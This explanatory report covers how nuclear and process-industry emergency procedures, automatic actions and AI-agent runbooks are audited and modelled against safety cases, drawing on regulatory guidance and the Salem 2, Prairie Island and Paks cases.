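# How emergency procedures and automatic actions are checked against safety cases, in high-hazard industries and for AI agents

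## Emergency procedures, automatic actions and safety cases

Nuclear power stations, oil refineries and other plants whose failure can do great harm depend on actions that people planned long before any failure. Some of these actions are written in an emergency operating procedure (EOP), which a control-room crew follows once an accident has begun. Others are automatic actions, which a machine takes by itself when a measured value crosses a set limit. For example, a reactor may shut down because the pressure in its cooling circuit has fallen too far. Both kinds of action often have to be taken before anyone knows the cause. Falling pressure may mean a broken pipe or a valve stuck open, and the crew may not have time to find out which.

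A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a facility is acceptably safe. It rests in part on assumptions about these actions, such as "the emergency pumps start" or "the crew closes this valve within half an hour". If the procedure names a different valve, or if following it takes the crew fifty minutes to reach the right one, the argument no longer describes the plant. Checking procedures and automatic actions against the safety case means looking for such mismatches before an accident exposes them.

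### Safety cases and accident analysis

*Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, describes a safety case as the whole body of documents that links claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim might be that the fuel stays intact in normal operation and in expected faults. The arguments give the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence includes calculations, test results, operating records and data on how people perform. Under the guide, a safety case should produce operating instructions and emergency plans, as well as operating limits, maintenance and training, so in principle a procedure is derived from the safety argument that relies on it. The guide's symptoms of a poor safety case include a key safety measure that was never put into practice at the plant and a poorly supported claim that operators will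 act in time.

In nuclear licensing, the safety analysis report contains much of the safety case. WENRA's *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), the common requirements of the Western European nuclear regulators, oblige the company that runs a plant to describe both its accident analyses and its emergency operating procedures (EOPs) in that report, but including both does not ensure that they are consistent.

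Engineers use accident analysis to calculate how a plant would behave after a given fault, under stated assumptions about equipment and people. They choose a starting event, such as a break in a particular pipe, and run a computer model of the plant. They then compare the calculated pressures, temperatures and flows over time with limits that the plant must not exceed. In its 2019 guide to accident analysis, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the aim as confirming that the equipment, together with the operators' actions where these matter, keeps radioactive releases below acceptable limits.

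A design basis accident is one that engineers design the plant to withstand and must show it can withstand. Some countries classify accidents and lesser disturbances by frequency. In the IAEA's example, design basis accidents have a yearly frequency between one in a hundred and one in a million. Anything more frequent counts as an "anticipated operational occurrence", a disturbance that may well happen during the plant's lifetime. "Design extension conditions", such as accidents in which several systems fail together, are beyond the design basis, and the rules for analysing them are less strict.

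A credited action is any action, human or automatic, that the safety case relies on. Under the IAEA guide, analysts may credit a correct human action only if they can show that the course of the accident allows it, given the written procedures, training, working conditions and information that the staff would have. They must also allow the crew some time to diagnose the event and begin to act. The guide gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. For a design basis accident, the safety case therefore relies mostly on automatic actions at first and on people later. Whether a credited action is believable depends on the time available, which is how long the plant can wait for it, and the time required, which is how long people or machines need to complete it.

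### A water-cooled reactor in brief

Most of the nuclear examples concern pressurised water reactors. In these plants, pumps drive water through the core, where the fuel heats it. This water, the primary coolant, stays under such high pressure that it does not boil. A tank of water and steam, called the pressuriser, controls the pressure, and relief valves at its top open when the pressure gets too high. The hot coolant then flows through thin tubes inside the steam generators and heats separate water outside the tubes, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A strong building, the containment, encloses the reactor and its primary circuit.

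Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of fission continue to decay and give off heat. This decay heat is some 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and still about 1 per cent a few hours later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is 30 megawatts, which is enough to boil away the water around the fuel if nothing carries the heat off.

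Cooling therefore has to continue, and it can fail in two main ways. The primary circuit can lose water through a leak, in which case emergency injection (also "safety injection") pumps more in. Or the steam generators can run short of water on their outer side and stop removing enough heat, in which case emergency feedwater pumps supply more. If the steam generators are lost altogether, the crew can still inject cold water into the primary circuit and let hot water and steam out through the pressuriser's valves, which is called feed and bleed. Throughout, the crew watches how far the primary coolant is from boiling, because a shrinking margin is an early sign that the core is losing its cooling.

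### From alarm to severe accident

These actions are used in a rough order. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012) is part of a pre-construction safety report for the EPR, a French-designed reactor that the two companies proposed to build in Britain. It shows how that design marks the steps.

When an alarm sounds, the crew opens the matching alarm sheet and carries out the response while the plant keeps running. Ordinary control systems may correct the disturbance on their own. If a measured value crosses a protection limit, the reactor shuts down automatically (a "trip"), and emergency injection may also start. A trip or injection signal takes the EPR crew out of normal operation and into the emergency operating procedures (EOPs), as does a severity 4 alarm or an explicit direction in a normal procedure or alarm sheet. One of the crew's early tasks is to confirm that the automatic actions have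 happened.

The crew stops using the emergency operating procedures when the plant reaches a safe and steady state, and normal operation or repair follows. The crew also leaves them if the temperature of the water or steam leaving the core passes 650 °C, which means the procedures have failed to protect the core, and switches to severe accident management. In some shutdown states the core thermometers are unavailable, so the criterion is radiation inside the containment instead. AREVA NP and EDF make the switch to severe accident management irreversible, and an authorised person must decide to make it.

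EOPs are meant to prevent damage to the fuel. Severe accident guidelines apply once the core is melting, when the priority becomes keeping the containment intact and limiting the release of radioactive material. This can require steps that an EOP would forbid. At French plants, responsibility also passes at this point from the control-room crew to emergency teams with their own guide, according to ASNR's *Complementary safety assessments*.

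### Event-based, symptom-based and state-oriented procedures

Crews must first choose the right emergency operating procedure (EOP), and these procedures differ most in what the crew must know to make that choice.

An event-based procedure requires the crew to identify the accident first. If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, for example, primary pressure falls and radioactivity appears in the steam, which should contain almost none. From these signs the crew concludes that a tube has ruptured and takes out the procedure for that event. According to footnotes in WENRA's requirements, such a procedure typically contains information for determining the plant's status, the automatic actions that will probably follow from the event, and the crew's later steps towards a stable shutdown. Because the writers knew which fault the procedure covers, they could fit the steps closely to it.

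Event-based procedures depend on the crew's diagnosis of the event. The IAEA's guide for companies that run nuclear plants, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), describes their limits. The safety analysis report covers a finite number of events. Most event-based procedures assume that an event follows a certain course, and they have no transition points from one procedure to another, so a crew facing a steam-line break and a loss of coolant together has no prescribed way to proceed. French engineers met the same limits in practice. According to ASNR's *La conduite incidentelle et accidentelle*, a textbook chapter on the history of these procedures, crews had no means of revisiting their first diagnosis when the plant stopped behaving as expected. Writing procedures for more combinations of events would only have made it harder to choose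 among them.

A symptom-based procedure starts from measured plant conditions. Its writers define and rank a short list of critical safety functions, such as keeping the chain reaction stopped, the core cooled and the containment closed. The crew checks the readings for each function and acts on any function that is threatened. If the coolant leaving the core is close to boiling, the crew makes sure that emergency injection is running, whether the water is escaping through a broken pipe or an open valve. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania pushed regulators towards such procedures, and NRC's *Task HF4*, a record of the American regulator's programme, gives the objective as procedures that let crews control an upset without first diagnosing the event that began it. Only trials with people can settle whether crews can really do without a diagnosis.

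Regulators now favour symptom-based procedures but still allow event-based ones. For design basis accidents, WENRA accepts symptom-based procedures or a mixture of the two. For accidents somewhat beyond the design basis, it requires symptom-based procedures unless the company can justify an event-based approach.

The French state-oriented approach (*approche par états*) also fits WENRA's definition of a symptom-based procedure, but it goes further. The utility EDF and the reactor builder Framatome proposed it and began discussions with the French safety authorities in 1984. They reasoned that the physical states a reactor can end up in are few enough to list, even though accidents can unfold in countless ways. On the EPR, six "state functions" describe the plant: whether the chain reaction is under control, how much water the primary circuit holds, how well heat leaves it, whether the steam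 generators are intact, how much water they hold, and whether the containment is intact. Each pattern of degradation leads to a strategy, and there are eight strategies for accidents that begin with the primary circuit closed.

If the water in the reactor vessel falls below the outlet pipes, the crew applies the strategy for restoring the primary water inventory, injecting as much water as it can while cooling the circuit and lowering its pressure. Diagnosis continues throughout, and the crew changes strategy when the level recovers. AREVA NP and EDF argue that this loop also catches mistakes, since a wrong action degrades the state of the plant and the next diagnosis will show it. That is plausible for errors that show up quickly on the instruments, but less clear for errors that show up slowly or are hidden by a faulty reading. In the EPR, a computer performs the diagnosis and displays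 the strategy to apply, so even the choice of procedure is partly automatic. The crew can still examine the logic, and can diagnose by hand if the system fails.

According to ASNR's chapter, the people justifying the approach had to show that the actions assigned to each state improve the situation for every event that can lead to it, without compromising what comes afterwards. EDF introduced the approach gradually. At first it served only as a last resort beside the event-based procedures. A safety engineer, separate from the operating crew, repeatedly checked the state of the plant and could have the crew abandon its procedure, for example when the core outlet temperature passed 350 °C. The first units to start up with a broader set of state-oriented procedures were at Penly and Golfech in 1990. Because these procedures depend on instruments that measure the state of the plant, the older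 900-megawatt units had to wait until EDF had fitted gauges for the water level in the reactor vessel, from the late 1990s on.

### Consistency in two directions

Consistency between the safety case and the plant's emergency actions has two parts, and a check of one does not cover the other.

Every action credited in the safety case must appear in a procedure or an automatic system. If the accident analysis assumes that the crew isolates a damaged steam generator 30 minutes after a tube breaks, an emergency operating procedure (EOP) must contain that step. The EOP's entry conditions must lead the crew to it in this accident, and a trained crew must be able to reach the step and complete it within the 30 minutes. AREVA NP and EDF state that emergency operation must allow the crew to perform the manual actions claimed in the safety analyses, within the time limits set there. In 2012 they could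 not yet show this for the British EPR, because nobody had written its operating instructions. The company that would run the reactor was to write them, and the two firms planned a final consistency check for the detailed design phase. This order of work is hard to avoid for a new reactor, but it means that the safety case can include claims about what people will do before there are instructions for them to follow.

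Everything that a procedure calls for or an automatic system does must stay within what somebody has analysed, because a step that rescues the plant in one accident may harm it in another. Cooling the primary circuit fast is right when the core is short of water, but too much cooling at high pressure can dangerously strain the reactor vessel. AREVA NP and EDF planned to test their procedures for such weaknesses. Neither a single false measurement nor the failure of equipment used beyond its qualified conditions must lead the crew to make the emergency unacceptably worse. If a procedure fails the test, the designers change either the procedure or the equipment.

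Automatic actions need the same scrutiny even when the accident analysis does not credit them, because they can still determine how an accident goes. Under the IAEA guide, engineers doing a cautious analysis take no benefit from ordinary control systems, but assume that these systems start up if that would make the accident worse.

Checking control-room procedures against the safety analysis is harder when the procedures are symptom-based or state-oriented, because their main advantage is that they apply to accidents nobody foresaw. AREVA NP and EDF describe a potentially unlimited set of situations, and no one can calculate them all. The IAEA recommends analysing by safety function instead of by accident. For each critical safety function, engineers should show that the general set of crew actions can withstand the most severe challenge to that function. This is a reasonable substitute,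 though it relies on the engineers having found the most severe challenge.

Licensing calculations are deliberately pessimistic about equipment, whereas the calculations behind an emergency operating procedure (EOP) try to be realistic, because a crew needs to know what the plant will probably do. EOPs may also use any equipment that might help, including equipment without a safety classification, and the IAEA even allows systems to be used beyond their original function. An EOP step with no counterpart in the licensing calculations is therefore not necessarily a fault, and an auditor should check whether any other analysis supports it.

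Verification checks that a procedure is technically correct and follows its sources, and validation checks that it works when people use it. A procedure can pass both and still disagree with the safety case if its sources were out of date or the trial left out an action that the safety case relies on. Procedures and safety cases also become inconsistent as companies modify their plants, so the IAEA asks companies to keep a mechanism for cross-checking operating procedures against the safety analysis report whenever they change the procedures.

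### Runbooks

A runbook is a set of steps, written as text or code, for responding to a known kind of failure in a computer system. The steps might include restarting a server or sending users' requests to another data centre. An on-call engineer, a script or an AI agent (an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools) may perform them.

A runbook resembles an EOP: it is written in advance, an alarm usually triggers it, and its early steps may alter a live system before anyone has found the cause. The distinction between events and symptoms also applies. Operators need a diagnosis before they can use a runbook for "the main database has failed". They need only a measurement to use one for "more than 5 per cent of requests return errors", so its writer has to ask whether a restart is safe for every fault that could produce that error rate.

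## Document audits and inspections

In a document audit, the auditor checks the emergency operating procedures (EOPs), the safety analysis report and the records that connect them for disagreements. This requires no simulator or new calculation. The audit can be done by a company's own staff or by a regulator's inspectors, who may also walk through the plant, question the crews and ask for tests.

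### Tracing a step back to its source

Most American EOPs derive from rewrites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required after the Three Mile Island accident. Owners of similar reactors worked with the reactors' designer to write generic technical guidelines, which set out a strategy for a reference plant and the analysis behind it. Each company then adapted the guidelines to its own plant and turned the result into an EOP, using a writer's guide (house rules on wording and layout). It then verified and validated the EOP and trained its crews.

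An auditor can follow this path backwards from a single step. Suppose a pipe has broken and emergency pumps are injecting water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps have to start drawing on the water that has leaked out and collected at the bottom of the containment, so that it keeps circulating through the core. An EOP step tells the crew to begin this switchover to recirculation when the water in the tank falls to a certain level.

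The auditor looks for that level in the plant-specific guideline and asks where the number came from. The reference plant may have a bigger tank, or valves that crews move by hand where this plant has automatic ones. The company should have recorded each such difference and justified it in writing. A difference without a justification may be harmless, but the auditor cannot tell until an engineer explains it. Further back, the generic guideline gives the purpose of the step and the analysis that supports it. Each record can expose a different kind of mistake:

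| Record | What the auditor compares | A mistake this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Generic technical guideline | The EOP's actions with the strategy that engineers analysed | The EOP omits an action that the strategy needs |
| Plant-specific guideline | This plant's equipment and settings with those of the reference plant | Somebody copied the tank level from a plant with a larger tank |
| Writer's guide | The wording of the step with the house rules | Crews could read a condition in two ways |
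| Finished EOP | The step with the plant-specific guideline | The step names the wrong valve |
| Verification and validation records | The trials with the failures that the step has to cope with | Nobody tried the step with a stuck valve |
| Training records | What crews practised with the current EOP | Crews still practise the old sequence |

From 1988 the NRC sent teams to plants to make such comparisons, and summarised the results in NUREG-1358 and its 1992 supplement. The teams also walked through steps in the control room and the plant, and watched crews use the EOPs on simulators. Recurring problems included departures from the generic guidelines without written justification, and weak verification and validation.

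This chain leads back to the realistic analysis behind the generic guidelines and does not necessarily pass through the safety analysis report, which rests on the plant's own licensing calculations. An EOP can therefore follow its guideline and still take longer to carry out than the report allows. To find such mismatches, the auditor has to take each action credited in the report and look for the matching step in the EOP. The auditor should also count the steps that come before it. If the report allows ten minutes for an action on the ninth page of a procedure, the auditor should ask for evidence that crews reach it in that time.

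### The common European requirements

WENRA gives companies more freedom over which documents they produce and sets requirements mainly for the finished procedures. Companies must develop EOPs systematically and support them with realistic, plant-specific analysis done for that purpose, so they cannot just cite their licensing calculations or an analysis of a similar reactor. The EOPs must also be consistent with the alarm sheets and the severe accident guidelines.

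Some of these requirements are easy to audit on paper. EOPs for design basis accidents must rely on adequately qualified equipment and instruments, meaning the company has shown that they will work in accident conditions. An auditor can list every gauge the crew must read during a procedure and look each one up in the qualification records. For accidents beyond the design basis, WENRA asks only that the procedures rely "primarily" on qualified equipment, so an unqualified gauge needs a closer look but is not automatically a failure. The procedures must also be workable when every nuclear installation on the site has an accident at once. At a site with two reactors, the auditor can check whether both sets of procedures rely on the same portable pump or technician.

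The company must verify and validate procedures in the form crews will use, as far as practicable, and must take account of the working environment and the number of people available. In a footnote, WENRA adds that where a procedure expects people to operate equipment by hand, they must be able to do so. The company must also document its method, which auditors can then inspect, and use representative simulations for validation.

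WENRA also makes the safety analysis report the basis for judging changes to the plant and to "operating practices". The company must make an initial safety assessment of any modification, and people who were not immediately involved in designing the change must review it. A periodic safety review must cover the whole plant at least every ten years. Procedures and accident analysis are two of its fourteen required subjects, and the reviewers must consider the cumulative effect of their findings. The cumulative effect matters because a dozen small changes can each look acceptable but together use up the time that a crew was supposed to have. Ten years is a long time for a mismatch to remain, so the reviews of individual changes have to catch most mismatches.

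### British guidance on human action

In its guide for inspectors, *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022), Britain's ONR expects a company whose safety case relies on people to justify why a better engineered measure was not reasonably practicable. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) ranks passive measures, such as a shielding wall, first, followed by equipment that starts automatically, equipment that somebody has to start by hand, and lastly administrative measures, which depend on people following rules. A company may still add a lower-ranked measure as an extra barrier.

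If the safety case relies on a human action, the company has to support that claim with evidence, and it needs more evidence the more the action is meant to reduce the risk. Inspectors look for evidence that the action is feasible and that people can perform it reliably with the equipment, instructions and surroundings they would have at the time, which may be very different from normal after a fault. For an action that is meant to reduce the risk a lot, ONR expects a task analysis, which breaks the task down into what a person has to notice, decide and do. It also expects trials where feasible, or at least a walk-through with the people who would do the job.

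The 2022 guide extends this to actions that the safety case does not formally list as safety measures. For example, a calculation of a worker's radiation dose might assume that the worker leaves the room within two minutes of an alarm. The calculated dose then depends on a human action, which an instruction and training should support. Auditors can easily miss these assumptions because they appear in the inputs to a calculation rather than in a list of claimed actions. ONR also warns against counting several human checks as independent. Two people who read the same faulty gauge will probably make the same mistake, so a safety case that multiplies their error rates will make the risk look much lower than it is.

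ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* covers operating rules, which are the limits and conditions that keep a plant within what its safety case has justified. They can include the time within which operators must act. ONR wants a "golden thread" from each rule back to the safety case, and treats a rule that rests only on a management decision as a possible sign of weakness. Rules should also be separate from instructions. For example, the maximum number of cans allowed in a plutonium glovebox is a rule, while the steps for moving cans in and out are an instruction. This separation helps in an audit because the auditor still has a fixed limit to check the instructions against when the company rewrites them. Where a rule calls for a response, the safety case should contain evidence that people and equipment can complete it in the specified time.

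Under the 2022 guide, a company needs a way to stop new versions of a procedure from undermining the safety case, and a way to update the procedures when the safety case changes. The second is easy to neglect. For example, an engineer who recalculates an accident and finds that the crew has 20 minutes to respond instead of 30 may not know which procedures depend on the old figure.

The 2022 guide also covers computerised procedures, which range from text on a screen to systems that carry out a sequence of steps themselves. The crew must stay in command. They should be able to interrupt an automatic sequence safely at any point, see all the data the computer evaluates, and notice if the computer fails. The computer may make only deterministic decisions, such as yes or no, and should not choose which procedure to use. It should reach the same result as an operator working through the same steps.

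In the EPR, a computer displays the strategy to apply, which makes it less clear that the crew chooses it. The crew can check the computer's logic, but it is harder to establish whether they would overrule the display under pressure. An inspector would want evidence from trials before accepting that the crew makes the choice.

### The 2026 draft of the British principles

ONR (2026) consulted from 27 July to 18 September on a new edition of its principles, which would replace *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The final text is due by the end of the year. Inspectors use the principles to judge safety cases, though most of the principles are not themselves legal requirements. The revision is part of a wider effort to make safety cases shorter and more useful to the people who run the plants. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*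 (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool.

The draft keeps much of the material on procedures, including conditions much like the IAEA's for crediting a human action in a design basis accident. It also introduces the term "human based safety claim" for any human action that contributes importantly to reducing risk. The company would have to define each claim, classify it by importance and enter it in the fault schedule, the table that lists the safety measures for each fault. The principle with the same number in the 2014 edition was that administrative controls should be systematically identified. If companies fill in the fault schedule properly, an auditor will have a ready-made list of credited human actions to trace.

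The draft also changes the wording of the 30-minute rule, under which a power reactor should need no human action for roughly half an hour. The 30 minutes now run from the fault, rather than from the start of the safety system's action as in the 2014 version quoted in ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The draft also limits the rule to "critical" safety functions and allows exceptions that the company has "appropriately justified".

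If a slow leak goes unnoticed for ten minutes before a safety system starts, the plant should need no human action until about 40 minutes after the leak began under the 2014 wording, but only until about 30 minutes after under the draft. The draft therefore leaves the crew 20 minutes from the moment the safety system starts. For faults that take time to detect, the new wording requires less of the equipment and may require more of the crew, though it makes almost no difference for faults that trigger a safety system within seconds.

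The change brings Britain closer to its neighbours, because WENRA also counts from the initiating event and accepts earlier human action if the company justifies it. Elsewhere in the draft, ONR still expects companies to show that people can complete their actions in the time available, including the time they need to understand the situation. But WENRA also requires that clear written procedures support the early action and that crews practise them regularly on a full-scope simulator. The draft principle does not repeat this condition, although more detailed guidance could. ONR does not include the new starting point among the changes it describes in its consultation document, so an auditor who finds "30 minutes" in a safety case should check which event the time is counted from.

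Under another new passage, the owner of a safety case written with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) should oversee what the AI produces and tell readers where it substantially influenced the content or analysis. This matters for document audits because they treat agreement between two documents as evidence. If the same AI model drafted both the safety case and the procedure, it could have made the same error in both, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

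### Changing a procedure without approval

American nuclear companies can make many changes at their plants without asking the NRC first. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 sets the limits for changes to the plant and procedures as described in the final safety analysis report.

Until the end of the 1990s, a company needed approval in advance for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), a change counted as one if it might increase the probability or harm of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report had analysed, or create a different type of accident or malfunction. The same applied if the change might reduce the margin of safety defined in the basis for the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence). In principle, even a tiny increase in probability counted.

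The NRC had to review any change that raised an unreviewed safety question before it was made, but this did not mean the change was unsafe. Not every departure from the report raised such a question. One company modified its system for taking samples after an accident, and operators then had to perform more actions to bring it into service. The NRC decided that this did not raise an unreviewed safety question because a mistake in the extra steps would hardly affect the consequences of an accident, the crew had other ways of taking samples, and the margin of safety stayed the same.

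The NRC was much stricter about replacing an automatic action with a human one, or changing how long a crew had to act. It expected most such changes to need its approval. Its guidance ruled out manual action as a substitute for the automatic protection of safety limits, and treated other substitutions as temporary until the company had repaired the automatic system. The 1984 industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 allowed an operator to perform a safety action only if one mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

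When reviewing a proposed human action, the NRC typically wanted to know exactly what the operators would do, which route they would take to the equipment, and how harsh the conditions would be along the way. It looked at the instructions, the training, and any extra people or tools. It checked that the control room had qualified instruments to show that the action was needed and that it had worked. It also asked how the crew would recover from a credible mistake and how long that would take. A reviewer who reads only the emergency operating procedure will miss most of this information.

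In 1999 the NRC replaced the unreviewed safety question with eight criteria. An increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood of malfunctions or the consequences of either now required approval only if it was "more than minimal". Companies also needed approval for a change that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result, would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or departed from a method of analysis described in the report. A change to the technical specifications still required a licence amendment.

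The 1999 rule's definition of the procedures described in the safety analysis report includes "assumed operator actions and response times". A company can therefore reword an EOP step without approval, but if the new version gives the crew less time than the report describes, the company has to evaluate the change against the eight criteria. This process can fail if staff don't notice that the step has a counterpart in the report, or if they misjudge whether an increase in risk is more than minimal. An auditor should look at changes that staff screened out early as well as those that received a full evaluation, because a change that nobody connected with the report will have left very little paperwork.

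### Salem 2 and Prairie Island

The NRC issued its 1997 notice because more companies were crediting human actions in place of automatic ones, or changing the times they had claimed. The notice described two plants in detail. The NRC chose them as examples of the problem, so they don't show how common it was, but both show how a plant can differ from its safety case.

The safety case for Salem Unit 2, a pressurised water reactor in New Jersey, depended on the switchover to recirculation. After questions during the plant's original licensing, the company proposed between 1983 and 1986 to replace a fully manual switchover with a semiautomatic one. The company and the NRC resolved discrepancies in the concept between 1986 and 1989, and the NRC approved it as part of a licence amendment. When the tank reached its low-level alarm, some valves would move automatically and the crew would carry out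 more than ten manual actions. The design had to keep the emergency pumps supplied and water flowing to the core without interruption. Engineers had set the alarm level to give the crew enough time.

In March 1996 the company revised its EOPs, which according to the NRC amounted to a new switchover design. The new design required the crew to act faster and, in certain cases, interrupted the flow of water to the core. For a small break in the primary circuit, it assumed the crew had 11.3 minutes in total to complete the switchover.

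The NRC carried out a special inspection between 24 March and 17 April 1997, a year after the change. The inspectors focused on the hardest case for the crew, in which the valve between the storage tank and the low-pressure pumps fails to close automatically. The EOPs contained extra steps for this failure, but the plant's simulator could not model it. The trials the company had used to support the new time did not include the failure or allow for the extra steps. The company's analysis had also left out credible mistakes that would slow a crew down, such as skipping a step or performing a wrong one.

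The NRC concluded that the change raised an unreviewed safety question and that the company had not adequately justified the change. Crews might not have enough time, or might make errors that worsened an accident. The inspectors found that nobody had good evidence that a crew would succeed in the case that mattered most, though they did not show that a crew would have failed.

An auditor could have found both problems without a simulator. Comparing the revised EOP with the safety analysis report would have shown a different sequence, a shorter time and an interruption in flow that the approved design was meant to prevent. Comparing the EOP's contingency steps with the list of trials would have shown that one step had no trial. The company's own evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59 should have stopped the change, but the company reached the wrong conclusion, as the NRC recorded in an earlier notice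 about the same case. But checking the EOP against its own technical guideline might have found nothing wrong, because a company can revise both together.

At the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, an emergency intake line was supposed to bring in enough river water to supply the cooling pumps after an earthquake. During a self-assessment in June 1995, the company realised that the original test had not shown enough flow through the line when the river was low. In a special test that November, the line did not deliver the flow stated in the safety analysis report even at normal river levels, and engineers calculated that it could not do so at low levels either.

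The company responded by relying on operators to shut off cooling water to nonessential equipment. To allow time for this, it assumed that an intake canal not designed for earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one, and that the river would not fall to its low level within that hour. In December 1995 the NRC found that this changed the plant's design basis. The safety analysis report had never evaluated the canal for this purpose, and the new human actions could introduce failures that nobody had analysed. The NRC took enforcement action against the company.

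At Prairie Island, the crew had a defined action and an hour to perform it, but the hour depended on the company's assumption that the canal would survive. An auditor who checked only the crew's part would have found no problem. Whenever a safety case gives a time available, the auditor has to check the physical assumptions behind it as carefully as the steps in the procedure.

### Oil, gas and chemical plants

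Rules outside the nuclear industry connect emergency actions to the safety argument more loosely. Britain's 2015 offshore safety case regulations require the operator of an oil or gas installation to follow the procedures and arrangements in its current safety case. At the most hazardous British chemical sites, the operator must show in a safety report that it has drawn up an internal emergency plan. The American process safety management standard for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals does not require a safety case. Employers must instead analyse the hazards of each process and write operating procedures that cover emergency shutdown, including who performs it and under what conditions. They must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate, review changes to procedures before making them, and audit their compliance at least every three years. An auditor can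 still compare the shutdown procedure with the hazard analysis, but there may be no calculated time limit for the shutdown. In that case, the auditor can confirm that the company has planned an action, but not that it will happen soon enough.

### What a document audit cannot show

An audit that compares documents can miss an error about the plant that the documents share. At Prairie Island, the safety analysis report gave an incorrect design flow for the emergency intake line, and a procedure that relied on that figure would have passed any comparison with the report. The company discovered the error by running water through the pipe. Audits are also poor at finding accidents that none of the documents describe, since there is nothing to compare.

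A well-written procedure may still contain the wrong action. ONR's guide on procedures helps human factors inspectors judge whether a procedure is clear, tested and controlled, but it deliberately gives no advice on judging the technical content. Judging that content requires engineers who can work out what a step would do to the reactor and how long it can safely be delayed.

Records of past trials are evidence only about the conditions that were tested. They may show that a trained crew finished in nine minutes on a simulator, with all the valves working and an instructor in the room. In a real accident, the crew may also start late. On paper, they begin as soon as a gauge reading passes a set value, but ONR warns that staff can lose valuable time because they are unwilling to accept that conditions have become bad enough to switch to the emergency procedures.

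## Accident calculations

Engineers use computer models to check whether a step in an emergency operating procedure (EOP) would save the plant, because they cannot break a pipe in a working reactor to test it.

### Running a procedure through a plant model

A plant model divides the reactor and its circuits into many connected volumes of water and steam. For each small time step, it calculates how much water, steam and heat pass between them, and from this how pressures, temperatures and water levels change. In 1979 General Electric used a model called SAFE to verify the operator actions in its new guidelines for small leaks. According to slides sent out by Buchholz (1979), a manager at the company, SAFE calculated the pressure and water level in the reactor vessel over time, when the emergency cooling systems would start, and how much water they would deliver.

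To test an EOP, engineers run an accident analysis that includes the procedure's steps. They choose the starting fault and the equipment that fails at the same time, such as one of the emergency pumps. They program the automatic actions to start at their set limits and the crew's actions to occur at stated times, such as "open the relief valve at 20 minutes". A common requirement is that the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, stays below about 1,200 °C, because hotter cladding reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle.

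Engineers need several runs to judge a step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cladding peaks at 700 °C if the crew opens the valve at 20 minutes, 950 °C at 30 minutes and 1,300 °C at 40 minutes. The time available is then between 30 and 40 minutes. A run in which the crew never opens the valve shows whether the plant needs the action. Engineers should also simulate the step in other faults that produce the same readings, because a crew using a symptom-based procedure may take it in any of them.

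All this depends on the model being right. The NRC's *Task I.C* records that, after Three Mile Island, the agency compared its own calculations with the methods reactor vendors were using to write emergency procedures. Engineers also compare models with experiments. The NRC's *Resolution of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5, "Automatic Trip of Reactor Coolant Pumps"* (1983) concludes that calculations by the vendor Babcock & Wilcox acceptably predicted a test at LOFT, a small experimental reactor in Idaho.

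### Pessimistic and realistic assumptions

For design basis accidents, WENRA requires analysts to assume that the worst single failure of safety equipment occurs, that the remaining safety systems perform at whatever level makes the accident worst, and that one control rod sticks outside the core. A plant that survives this combination should survive milder versions of the same accident. For accidents beyond the design basis, WENRA asks for analysis that is not "unduly conservative", but it still asks for a sufficient margin to "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse.

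Pessimistic assumptions suit licensing, where the question is whether the plant stays within a limit. They can mislead the writer of a procedure, because an assumption that is pessimistic about one limit may be optimistic about another. For example, an analyst checking whether the core gets enough water might assume that only one of three emergency pumps works. Under that assumption, the crew should inject as much water as possible for as long as possible. In the real plant, all three pumps will probably start, and the same instruction could fill the primary circuit, raise the pressure and force open a relief valve.

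Realistic assumptions also have a weakness, because they leave out cases where events go worse than expected. Engineers therefore need to start with the most likely course of events and then vary the equipment failures and the timing of the crew's actions.

### The Paks calculations

The Paks plant in Hungary has four Soviet-designed pressurised water reactors. In the late 1990s it developed new emergency operating procedures under the lead of the American vendor Westinghouse. The engineers wrote down their strategies, then listed the questions they could settle only by calculation. KFKI-AEKI, a research institute in Budapest, ran about 50 cases on a plant model called RELAP5. The plant company describes the results in *Safety Analyses Supporting the Symptom Oriented Emergency Operating Procedures*, held in the IAEA's INIS archive.

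In the old procedure for a leak, crews stopped the leak by closing valves that isolate the affected loop of the primary coolant circuit. The plant's accident analyses and final safety report had never considered this action, and one of the basic rules for the new EOPs was that they must not contradict the design basis. The calculations also revealed a physical problem that a document audit could not have found. With the leak closed off and three high-pressure pumps still injecting, the circuit filled up, and the crew had less than five minutes to keep the pressuriser's relief valve from opening. The plant decided that crews should not close the loop valves while any of those pumps was running.

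The same pumps could also cause a problem if they started when they were not needed. Under a new reactor protection system, a false signal would start all three together. In the calculation, the relief valve opened after 5 minutes and the pressuriser was full after 15, so the engineers concluded that the crew should intervene within 15 minutes. This applied to units with old relief valves, which opened at 136 bar. The new valves open at 138 bar, the pressure at which the pumps can no longer inject, so crews on units with these valves did not need to intervene urgently.

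In other cases the calculations set the pace or the starting point of a step:

- **Cooling without the main pumps.** When water circulates only because hot water rises, cooling the plant at 20 °C an hour let steam form at the top of the reactor vessel. Cooling at 14 °C an hour did not.
- **Feed and bleed.** The engineers started it when the coolant leaving the core had reached 320, 500 and 650 °C, and it worked each time. They told crews to start when the water in every steam generator had fallen to 300 millimetres, which leaves plenty of room for a slow crew.
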